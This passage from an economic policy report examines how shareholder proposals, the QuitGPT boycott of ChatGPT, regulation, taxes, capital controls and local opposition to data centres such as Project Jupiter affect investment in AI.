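| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The founders' control obscures considerable support for AI proposals, but all four proposals would have lost even without that control. Passing them would not have reduced spending either, because three were requests for a report and one was a request to change a committee's duties. Alphabet cited its risk and compliance committee, which it had set up in October 2025 and which met once that year, as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight.

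Shareholder proposals also did poorly outside the technology industry. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) counts about 789 proposals submitted to US companies, down from 951 a year earlier, and reports that about 7% of those that reached a vote won a majority. The Securities and Exchange Commission had largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude seven in 2026, and none came to a vote. In 2025 it had tried to exclude twelve, and shareholders still voted on four.

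Large funds could change these results, but they often side with the board. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, owns about 1% of the big technology companies. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK studied its votes at more than 800 technology companies and found that it supported 89.8% of the boards' proposals and opposed 54.6% of those from shareholders, according to Moja Norwegia's *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (2026). Digi.no's *Å ikke velge er også et valg* notes that the fund several times voted against asking for information on AI ethics and risk. The fund replies that boards know their companies best and that a minority shareholder has more influence through private dialogue, though outsiders cannot easily check whether the dialogue works.

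The fund does sometimes oppose a board. In June 2026 it backed a call, already supported by investors managing $1.15 trillion, for Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The closest proposal on Alphabet's ballot concerned gaps in how the company governs users' and cloud customers' data. The proposal won 6% of the vote officially and an estimated 18.5% without the special shares.

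Interest among investors may still be growing. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries, and on 60 interviews, to examine what investors could realistically aim for and what help they would need. Most participants worked in stewardship teams, which vote and talk to companies on a fund's behalf, and dealt mainly with listed shares. They can question Alphabet or Microsoft, but most do not decide whether OpenAI gets more funding.

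### The boycott of ChatGPT

Customers have tried to withhold money too. In late January 2026, young American activists started QuitGPT, a campaign to persuade people to cancel ChatGPT. They objected to large donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund supporting Donald Trump, and to the immigration authorities' use of a tool built on OpenAI's technology. The marketing professor Scott Galloway inspired them by arguing that losing subscribers could unsettle the stock market and put pressure on Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. By mid-February, about 17,000 people had signed up.

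The boycott grew quickly when OpenAI agreed to work for the Pentagon, just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In early March, QuitGPT put its numbers at more than 2.5 million, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that this included people who had only pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. The campaign later raised its estimate to 4 million people who had "taken action".

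Independent signs of the boycott were strong but brief. Alberto reports in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that after the Pentagon deal, Americans' removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, while downloads fell by 13%. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. But ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if all 2.5 million supporters of the boycott had left, it would have lost less than 0.3% of its users.

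Alberto also estimates what a much larger boycott would cost. If 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying about $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, or $120 million over a year. That is 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026, and about as much cash as it expects to burn in a single day. OpenAI now expects to exceed that target, so the actual boycott does not seem to have noticeably reduced its sales.

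The boycott's effect is hard to separate from that of ordinary competition. ChatGPT's share of the US market for AI chatbot apps had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year before the campaign took off, as Google's Gemini and other rivals gained users. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* points out that free users who left may have saved OpenAI money, because the company no longer had to pay for the computing they used, but adds that losing users could also put off investors.

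The bigger problem for anyone who wants less money to go into AI is that customers who leave one AI company often switch to another. In an Instagram poll by Felix, a student newspaper at Imperial College London, about two-thirds of those who left ChatGPT chose Claude, 19% chose Gemini, and the rest chose other AI services (*Is any AI safe from your boycott?*). A newspaper's followers are not a representative sample, but other evidence also suggests that switching is easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 chatbot users and found that only 17.6% used a single service. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude as their main chatbot, 11 had come from ChatGPT.

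The boycott therefore moved revenue from one frontier developer to another. That was compatible with its organisers' aim of punishing OpenAI, but a campaign to shrink the industry would have to persuade people to give up chatbots, or at least stop paying for them. It would also have to persuade the large businesses that supply much of Anthropic's revenue.

After criticism of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, its chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly added safeguards to the deal and admitted to staff that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Employees and politicians had also criticised the deal, so the boycott was probably only one of the reasons for the change. But a few million dollars a month in lost subscriptions could hardly have forced it, which suggests that OpenAI was more worried about its reputation than about the money.

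## How investment responds to regulation, taxes and capital controls

When a saver sells shares, other investors can undo the effect by buying them. They should find a government's measures harder to undo, because a government can lower the return that every investor expects or forbid an investment outright. Economists have tested this by comparing companies or fields that a new policy affected with similar ones that it didn't. Suppose European start-ups raise 10% less money after a law takes effect, while American start-ups raise 5% more. Economists using this method, called difference-in-differences, would attribute the whole gap of 15 percentage points to the law. That is right only if funding for both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the law, and if the law had no effect on American start-ups.

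### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with the personal data of people in the EU, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares EU and US venture deals, in which investors buy stakes in young private companies, before and after enforcement began. Relative to the US, the number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6% and their average size fell by 39.6%.

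That estimate covered only about four months of enforcement. The published version of the study uses deals from January 2014 to April 2019 and finds a larger effect. EU ventures closed 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to the US, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. The fall was about 31% for ventures that rely heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The decline was steepest in the first six months, though part of it lasted into the next six.

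These percentages reflect growth that Europe missed more than money it lost. From 2017 to 2018, EU investment was roughly flat while investment elsewhere rose by about 50%, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Chill*. Some of the American growth may have been money that the GDPR drove out of Europe. The comparison would count that money twice, as a loss for the EU and a gain for the US, although worldwide investment had not changed. However, American ventures with European customers also have to obey the GDPR, which would make the measured gap too small. Jia and Wagman had support from Data Catalyst, an institute with links to the technology industry.

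Foreign investors reacted most. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that US investors led 20.6% fewer EU deals per month after enforcement of the privacy regulation began. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. US investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors, presumably because the Europeans understood the new rules better. In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compare industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. They find that funding rounds with US investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries relative to the others.

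So local investors did not replace the Americans, contrary to what a simple theory of replacement would predict. But the money that disappeared would mostly have gone to small, new companies, so a law like the GDPR would probably reduce the number of AI start-ups more than it reduced spending on the largest models.

There seems to be no comparable estimate yet for the EU's AI Act, whose requirements began to apply in stages in February 2025. An estimate will be hard to produce because American AI investment has boomed for reasons that have little to do with European law, which makes the US a poor comparison group.

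### China's action against its technology companies

From late 2020 the Chinese government acted against its largest internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi. It also forced the online tutoring industry to become nonprofit. Venture investors stopped investing for a few weeks in the summer of 2021, then resumed. They invested a record $130.6 billion that year, about 50% more than in 2020, according to The Japan Times (2022).

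Investors moved their money to industries that the Chinese government favoured, such as chips, robotics and biotechnology. Chinese chip start-ups raised $8.8 billion in 2021, more than six times as much as American ones. Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing firm that had put about 10% of its money into advanced technology and life sciences in 2010, planned to put all of its new money into those fields. A contributor to DigiChina, a Stanford University project, argues that "tech crackdown" is the wrong name for the government's campaign, since it left these industries almost untouched.

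*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, found that the targeted industries lost investment after China introduced competition rules for online platforms in February 2021. The study compared 41 industries in which the big platforms had been active with 127 in which they had not, using data from 2020 to 2022. Relative to the others, the exposed industries had 22.7% fewer investments a month and 17.4% fewer new companies. Most of the fall in investment came from early-stage funding. New companies in the exposed industries also became less likely to copy the platforms' business models.

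Rong and colleagues found little sign that investors had taken the money abroad. But the comparison has the same flaw as the European one. If the government was promoting some of the 127 other industries, those industries would have gained investment during the same months, and part of the gap would reflect their gains.

Chinese venture investment fell after the record year. MacroPolo's *Are China's VCs All In on Hard Tech?* (2024) examined more than 5,600 investments by 40 leading private venture firms. In 2022 and 2023 these firms made 46% fewer deals, worth 54% less, than in the two years before. But the study has no comparison group, and venture investment was falling in other countries too. The Diplomat (2024) reports that Chinese venture funding fell 36% in 2023, and attributes this to both a larger global slowdown and the government's unpredictable rules. It is hard to separate the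 effects of the slowdown and the rules using totals like these.

China's campaign against games, tutoring and online shopping is the clearest evidence that a state can redirect technology investment within months. The government had advantages that a Western one might lack. Investors knew from the Communist Party's five-year plan which industries it wanted to grow, and they could expect state support there. But the campaign sent money into chips, which AI development depends on, so it would not have suited anyone who wanted to slow AI.

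Stricter rules don't always drive investors away. In 2013 the US government closed several regional offices that enforced competition law. Afterwards, the states those offices had overseen had 11.8% fewer new venture-backed start-ups than would be expected from other states, according to *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023). Investors may have thought that start-ups there had less protection from powerful rivals. The American and Chinese results are compatible if investors accept familiar rules and mostly fear sudden new ones. If so, a government that wanted to make AI safer without reducing investment would have reason to announce its rules early and keep them stable.

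### Stem-cell research without federal money

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists first isolated them in 1998. Because isolating them destroys embryos, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for the research in August 2001. Scientists could use federal money to study existing cell lines, but not to create or study new ones. The policy did not limit private or state funding.

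Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to count how many later papers built on 16 important early papers on these cells, with separate counts for the US and other countries. They then did the same for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. RNA interference was a good comparison because it was also an American breakthrough from 1998, in a similar field, but the government had not restricted it.

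In 2002 and 2003, American follow-up research on stem cells was 59% lower relative to research elsewhere, after allowing for the trend in RNA interference research. From 2004 to 2007 it was 29% lower, and by 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Researchers at the top universities recovered almost completely, while those at other American institutions did not. Harvard and other leading institutions raised money from private donors, and private funding was soon about as large as public funding. Scientists who accepted both kinds of money had to keep separate laboratories, because they could not use federally funded equipment on cells excluded from federal funding. Others worked with colleagues abroad. State governments also promised money, but they made their first grants for research projects only in December 2005, so state funding can't explain how the recovery began.

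In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They based this on 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published from 1999 to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of these, about the same as their share of RNA interference research (34%) and of other stem-cell research (29%).

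The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both show a dip followed by a recovery. Scientists published only 42 papers on the cells in the first five years after the discovery, so even a severe dip in those years would hardly affect the total for the decade. Counting citations to 16 early papers misses work that began from entirely new methods, and counting papers gives a minor study the same weight as a breakthrough.

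The funding limits had the most effect on the work they targeted. American scientists created fewer new cell lines after 2001, though this work also rebounded after 2005, according to *Differential Impact of Science Policy*. By 2007 the states were providing $250 million a year for research on the cells. California alone produced 30% of American papers, while output fell in states that offered no money.

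In interviews that Vakili and colleagues cite, people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance gave them a real chance in the field. Countries that restricted the research itself, however, stayed behind. Germany, Italy, Japan and seven others, where laws or cultural norms constrained work on embryonic stem cells, contributed 28% of the papers on other stem cells but 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. This suggests that forbidding research holds it back for longer than refusing to fund it. But the restrictions may not explain the whole gap, because a country where the public supports a ban may also produce fewer scientists who want to do the work.

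Lost funding was much easier to replace for stem cell research than it would be for AI. A few rich donors could match the roughly $24 million that the federal government spent on research with human embryonic stem cells in 2005, but not the hundreds of billions of dollars that hyperscalers spend each year. However, most of the stem cell donors wanted cures and expected no profit, whereas AI developers can also offer investors a return.

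### US limits on investment in Chinese AI

US rules that took effect on 2 January 2025 forbid American investors from making some investments in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology or AI, and require them to report others to the Treasury. For AI, the rules depend on a system's purpose and the computing power used to train it. Americans may not invest in Chinese developers of military or mass-surveillance systems, or of models whose training exceeds a very high computing threshold.

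Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the COINS Act, which gives the Treasury $150 million a year for two years to run it. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed much stricter rules. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that the rules would forbid covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, however weak or harmless. A company that built a product on someone else's model would also count as a developer. The Treasury argues that no single measure can now distinguish advanced models from ordinary ones. The law requires final rules by 13 March 2027.

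The US Treasury's COINS Act proposal would still let Americans buy publicly traded shares. The ban would therefore fall mainly on venture deals and other private investments, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). A young Chinese developer would lose access to American venture firms, while an older, listed one could still have American shareholders. Their demand would support the price of any new shares the company sold.

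The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). That number is a poor measure of the effect on Chinese AI, because investors report only deals that the rules allow, not those they abandoned. A low number could mean that the rules deterred investors, or that few Americans wanted to invest in Chinese AI anyway.

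There appears to be no published estimate of how much the rules have changed Chinese AI funding since January 2025. Comparing funding before and after that date would be misleading, because investors and founders had known for years that the rules were coming. Caixin Global (2023) reported 18 months earlier that Chinese founders were already looking for money at home and in the Middle East. A better study would compare Chinese AI companies that had relied on American investors with similar companies that had not, much as Green and Vallee compared coal companies by the banks they had used.

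Evidence from the trade war that began in 2018 suggests that funds backed by the Chinese government might replace American investors. Chen, Gong and Li (2022), in *Coming to the Rescue*, compared Chinese industries that were more and less exposed to the trade war. Independent venture funds invested less in the more exposed industries, partly because they saw less chance of selling their stakes at a profit, but government-backed funds did not cut back. If government-backed funds treat AI the same way, the American rules will change who owns Chinese AI companies more than how much money those companies have.

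These rules were also not meant to slow AI as a whole. An American fund that can't invest in a Beijing developer may invest in a Californian one instead, so worldwide spending on AI could stay the same while some of it shifted from China to the United States.

### How research spending responds to its cost

A government can make an investment more expensive instead of forbidding it. The effect depends on the elasticity, which here means the percentage by which research falls when its cost rises by 1%.

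The best-known estimates of how tax relief affects research come from Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen's *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (2002). They compared how research changed in nine rich countries as governments introduced and changed tax relief between 1979 and 1997. A 10% fall in the cost of research raised research by just over 1% in the short run and just under 10% in the long run. Companies probably respond slowly because research projects last for years and researchers are hard to hire quickly.

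Suppose a tax makes AI research 10% more expensive for a developer that buys $10 billion of it a year. If its research compute falls in the same proportion as the rest of its research, the two models of AI progress described earlier give the following results:

| Effect of a 10% rise in cost | Elasticity of 0.1 | Elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the amount of research | 1% | 10% |
| Research the developer still buys, at the old prices | $9.9 billion | $9 billion |
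| Tax it pays | $990 million | $900 million |
| Extra time for a year's progress, if its computing would otherwise stay constant | 3 days | 1 month |
| Lasting delay, if its computing would otherwise grow fourfold a year | 3 days | 4 weeks |

The delay in the last row happens only once, because a constant tax rate lowers the amount of computing but not its later growth. To keep slowing AI down, the government would have to keep raising the tax. Even with the higher elasticity, a tax would have to roughly double the cost of research to halve the amount of research.

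Both elasticities may be wrong for AI. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen studied tax relief, mostly for research whose main cost was salaries, in industries where firms were not racing to build the same product. An AI developer that expects the winner to earn trillions of dollars might pay a 10% tax without cutting anything, while one that has already borrowed as much as it can might have to cut research by the full amount of the tax.

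When chipmakers can sell everything they make, a worldwide tax on AI chips might take some time to reduce the number in use. If developers would pay $30,000 for a chip and the tax takes $3,000 of that, the chipmaker could lower its price to $27,000 and still sell every chip at a profit. The tax would then come out of the chipmaker's earnings and, like a funding cut, would reduce the supply of chips only if it lasted for years.

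A tax in one place also moves research elsewhere. Daniel Wilson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, studied research tax credits in US states in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009). When research became 1% cheaper in a state, companies did about 2.5% more of it there in the long run, but nearly all of the increase came from other states. If a single state taxed AI research, nearly all of the research it lost would probably move to other states. Companies would find it harder to avoid a national tax, and harder still to avoid one that several large countries imposed together.

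### AI taxes proposed in 2026

Most of the AI taxes that politicians and researchers proposed in 2026 are not meant to slow AI. Faivre and Cen distinguish three purposes for such taxes in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026): discouraging a harmful activity, sharing AI's costs and gains more fairly, and paying for regulators. A tax rarely serves the first purpose and the other two equally well. In the example above, the government collects more when the developer hardly responds to the tax.

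**A token tax** is mainly a way to raise revenue. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies already charge many customers by the token. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that a company pay a percentage tax on top of its token charges. The money is meant to replace income taxes that governments would lose if AI took over people's jobs. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, even if the model ran elsewhere.

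To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would exempt from their tax both training and the tokens that one business buys from another. A token tax could even encourage research. If serving customers becomes less profitable and research remains untaxed, a developer with a fixed number of chips has a reason to move some of them to research. Over a longer period, though, lower earnings from customers would leave the developer less money for new chips. The AI Futures Project's plan to reserve at least 70% of computing for outside customers would instead limit the computing available for research.

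**A tax on computation** would charge developers for the number of calculations their chips perform, including those used for training. It would slow the development of new models more directly than the other proposals. Irwin and colleagues rate its risk to innovation as high and that of a token tax as low, so someone who wants to slow AI might prefer the tax on computation. But supporters of such a tax often want to make AI more efficient. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) discuss it as one way to reduce wasted computing and energy, then propose tradable permits for the computing that AI companies use to serve customers.

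Gains in efficiency can undermine efforts to slow AI progress. Bornstein and Bedi point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found cheaper ways to train and run its models after the US restricted exports of advanced chips. If a tax on computation led developers to discover better algorithms, it would lose part of its effect, and developers would still have those algorithms if a later government repealed the tax.

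Virginia's lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal for a much broader tax, of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, to reduce pollution, but they object that it would penalise data centres that use clean energy and would encourage companies to move.

Even that tax would be small compared with the price of the chips. An advanced Nvidia chip costs about $30,000, or $6,000 a year if it lasts five years. If it draws one kilowatt around the clock, including cooling, the tax would come to about $460 a year. That is less than 8% of the chip's yearly cost, and an even smaller share of the cost of the whole data centre. Faivre and Cen doubt that such a tax would reduce the number of data centres, but think it could lead companies to use less power and could pay for improvements to the grid.

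Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their shares, to start a public investment fund and give the public part of AI's profits. A one-time tax on value a company has already created doesn't make its next chip or training run more expensive. If the company could pay in new shares, it would keep its cash, and its existing owners would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. Investors might still demand a higher return if they expected a second levy.

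A public fund that owned shares in AI companies could also make AI harder to restrain, because the government would lose money whenever a new rule reduced the shares' value, as many savers already would. If the shares came with votes, the government could use them to press for safer conduct, but that would be a form of engagement and would not reduce investment.

Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Both proposals could reduce spending on AI if the rates were high enough, but neither is mainly meant to slow development. Any of these taxes would have a political advantage over most regulation, because the US Senate can pass tax laws with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, as Faivre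 and Cen note. Opponents can block most other bills unless 60 of the 100 senators support them.

### Tax breaks for data centres

Governments that want less investment in AI could start by ending their subsidies for it. Many US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Since 2025, federal law has also let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profit in the year they start to use it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years.

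Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips and servers:

- **State exemption:** If the state's ordinary sales tax is 6%, the exemption saves the company $600 million.
- **Federal deduction:** With a corporate tax rate of 21%, the company saves $2.1 billion of tax in the first year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same total, but only $420 million of it in the first year. At a cost of capital of 8%, getting the money sooner is worth about $290 million.

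Removing both would therefore raise the cost of the equipment by about 9%, close to the 10% in the earlier example. The delay to AI progress would be similarly small, at most about a month with the higher elasticity.

The federal deduction is also worth most to companies with large profits, such as Microsoft and Alphabet. OpenAI makes a loss, so it can't use the deduction itself until it becomes profitable, although a profitable company that leases equipment to it may pass on some of the benefit. Repealing the deduction would take money from the hyperscalers, which divestment and boycotts barely affect, but they could keep building without it.

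State exemptions are easier to attack because residents can see what their own state gives up. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them. Data centres may also receive a less obvious subsidy, because other customers may have to pay for power lines built for a data centre that then uses less electricity than planned. To address this, Ohio's utility regulator now requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they don't use it. This makes speculative projects riskier for developers but has little effect on well-funded data centres with steady demand.

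If Wilson's results for research apply to data centres, a state that ends its tax break alone will mostly send them to neighbouring states, as a town may when it refuses a building permit. The state would still stop subsidising buildings that employ few people once they are finished. The move matters little for AI development as a whole unless it delays the data centre or raises its cost.

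## Local opposition to data centres

Residents and local governments have recently held up far more planned AI spending than divestment or boycotts have. They do this mostly through the permit process. A company whose project is delayed keeps its money, but the delay can raise the cost of financing its next data centre.

Companies often build data centres with borrowed money and repay it from the tenant's rent. A late permit delays that rent while interest on the loan keeps adding up. Some leases also allow the tenant to cancel if the building isn't ready on time, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*. Lenders then have more reason to fear a default, so they charge more for the next loan or refuse it.

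A delay costs more the later it comes. Suppose capital costs 8% a year and a dispute holds up a $10 billion data centre for a year. The wait costs the company about $8 million if it has spent only $100 million on land and plans, but about $800 million if it has finished the building and installed the chips.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a data centre campus under construction near Santa Teresa, New Mexico. The cloud company Oracle plans to rent it to supply computing power to OpenAI. The campus would cost about $165 billion and draw 2.45 gigawatts, enough for about 1.8 million homes, according to TradingPedia's *Oracle Moves to Limit Risk on Flagship AI Data Center* (2026). Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) reported that about 20 banks agreed in November 2025 to lend roughly $18 billion for construction.

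The county supported Project Jupiter. Its commissioners had approved bonds for it in September 2025, and an environmental law firm sued them over how they held the meeting, according to the local broadcaster KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). Opponents had more success with the project's power supply. Jupiter is meant to generate its own electricity from natural gas in fuel cells, so it needs a state air quality permit and a 17-mile pipeline.

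New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land, and its completion date slipped from August 2026 to February 2027. The state's Supreme Court halted the air permit process for almost a month after environmental groups complained that it was unfair. A public hearing moved from September to December, and in November the state and the developers asked to postpone it again, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). By then the buildings were nearly finished but had no power.

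In September, news emerged that Oracle had sent the builder, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl, a force majeure notice. Companies use such notices to claim that events outside their control prevent them from meeting a contract. Oracle wants to be able to suspend some payments if the campus misses its planned 2028 opening.

The banks' loan lost value. On 18 September, banks were quoting it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, and their efforts to sell it to a wider group of investors had stalled, according to CNA's *Oracle's $18 billion data center debt under pressure, FT reports*. HSBC sold about $300 million of the loan at a price in the mid-80s of cents on the dollar shortly after Oracle's notice, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*.

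These prices affect what the next borrower pays. The loan runs for four years, with two optional one-year extensions, according to Construction Owners, so it had about three years left. Suppose it pays 7% interest. A buyer who pays 90 cents on the dollar would earn about 11% a year if the borrower repays in full, and a buyer who pays 85 cents would earn more than 13%. The existing borrower's interest rate doesn't change, so the banks take the loss. But few investors would make a similar new loan at 7% when they could buy this one. The banks also have to keep more Oracle-linked debt than they had planned, which leaves them less room to lend.

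It is unclear how much of the fall was due to permitting delays. Mint links it to delays in permitting the power supply, whereas CNA emphasises Oracle's heavy borrowing and its credit rating, which S&P cut in July to one notch above junk. Erickson, an economist interviewed in KRWG's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt* (2026), cites both explanations, along with investors' limited willingness to take on so much data centre debt. Bonds for other data centres also fell that autumn.

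Another Oracle project suggests that the permits were not the only cause. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026). US banks still pulled back from financing it because they doubted that demand for AI would last, according to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund*. The bond manager PIMCO took about $10 billion of the debt instead.

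### How many projects opponents have stopped

The Financial Times published three figures that other outlets have often repeated:

- **At least 47 large US projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026.** This count comes from RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation. RegLayer calls it conservative because it focused on the largest projects. The total does not separate local opposition from other causes.
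- **More than 1,000 communities seeking bans or restrictions.** The newspaper did this research itself. Hindustan Times describes these communities as having tried to introduce restrictions, but the Bulgarian outlet Fakti describes them as having only discussed them. The number with a ban in force is smaller, probably in the hundreds.
- **About 35% of the planned US pipeline credible.** Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimated how many planned projects were realistic. Companies announce far more data centres than they build, so opponents did not stop the other 65%.

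Three other organisations, Data Center Watch, Heatmap Pro and Relae, count only projects that met local opposition. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy. It published its first-quarter figures in *Q1 2026* (2026), and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports its second-quarter figures. Heatmap Pro belongs to the climate news site Heatmap, and its figures come from Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Relae's count appears in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

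| Who counted | What they counted | Quarter of 2026 | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | First | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | Second | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | Third | Not given | $130 billion |
| Relae | Stopped | Third | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap Pro's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Totals therefore depend on which projects a researcher can put a value on, which is likely one reason for the gap. Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans ended four, and the builders withdrew the other five.

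Both counts have grown rapidly. Relae found seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025. Heatmap Pro counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*.

Construction has grown quickly too. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* uses satellite images to date the start of construction at more than a thousand US data centres. Builders started work on 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, 28% less than in the second quarter but 55% more than a year earlier. October was the second-busiest month on record.

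Cleanview estimates that the data centres started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. Heatmap Pro counted $260 billion of projects cancelled in the first nine months of the year, but many of those might never have gone ahead anyway. If 35% of that total would otherwise have been built, in line with Bernstein's figure, opponents stopped about $91 billion of construction, or 8% of what would have started without them. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a developer whose computing power would have grown 2.2-fold a year would take about three weeks longer to make a year's progress if it lost 8% of each year's additions.

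That estimate is rough. The effect could be larger, because Heatmap thinks its own total is too low and opponents may concentrate on the projects most likely to be built. It would be smaller if some of the cancelled projects moved elsewhere.

### Other causes of delay

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the data centres due to open that year to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists three causes from the firm's report: limited power, community opposition and a shortage of grid equipment. Up to 11 gigawatts of the year's planned capacity showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). SemiAnalysis analysts Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) reject a similar claim that half of the US capacity planned for 2026 would be late or cancelled. They trace the claim to a Bloomberg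 article about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts.

A lack of tenants is an unlikely cause for now. The consultancy DatacenterHawk found that the share of rental data centre capacity standing empty worldwide fell from 3.5% to 1.8% in a year, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). A lack of workers didn't hold up Project Jupiter either, since more than 4,000 people were working there in October, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

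The effects of power shortages and opposition are harder to separate. Hindustan Times reports that regulators have refused to connect some data centres to the grid unless they supply their own electricity. A company that responds by building a gas plant then needs an air permit and perhaps a pipeline, and opponents can challenge both. Jupiter would probably have had power sooner with either a grid connection or fewer opponents.

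### Where blocked projects go

Nobody seems to have published data that follow blocked projects to new sites, so the evidence on leakage is indirect. It doesn't suggest that large numbers of projects are moving abroad. In the third quarter of 2026, tenants leased a record 13.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in North America, compared with 3.4 in the Asia-Pacific region and 1.1 in Europe.

Companies change regions when the usual ones fill up. The Nordic countries' share of the European market rose from less than 10% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the combined share of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin fell to 23%, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*. The article suggests that the cool Nordic climate may help, so local opposition was probably not the main reason. But the shift shows that much of the demand can move within two years.

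A large company loses little money by abandoning a data centre site early. Amazon bought a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, for $427 million in 2026 and planned to build four data centre buildings on it. After residents objected, it agreed never to build data centres on the land, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). It will use most of the site for housing and other purposes, and give the county 25 acres and $5 million. Even if Amazon lost the full purchase price, the loss would equal about 0.2% of the four big hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure in the third quarter.

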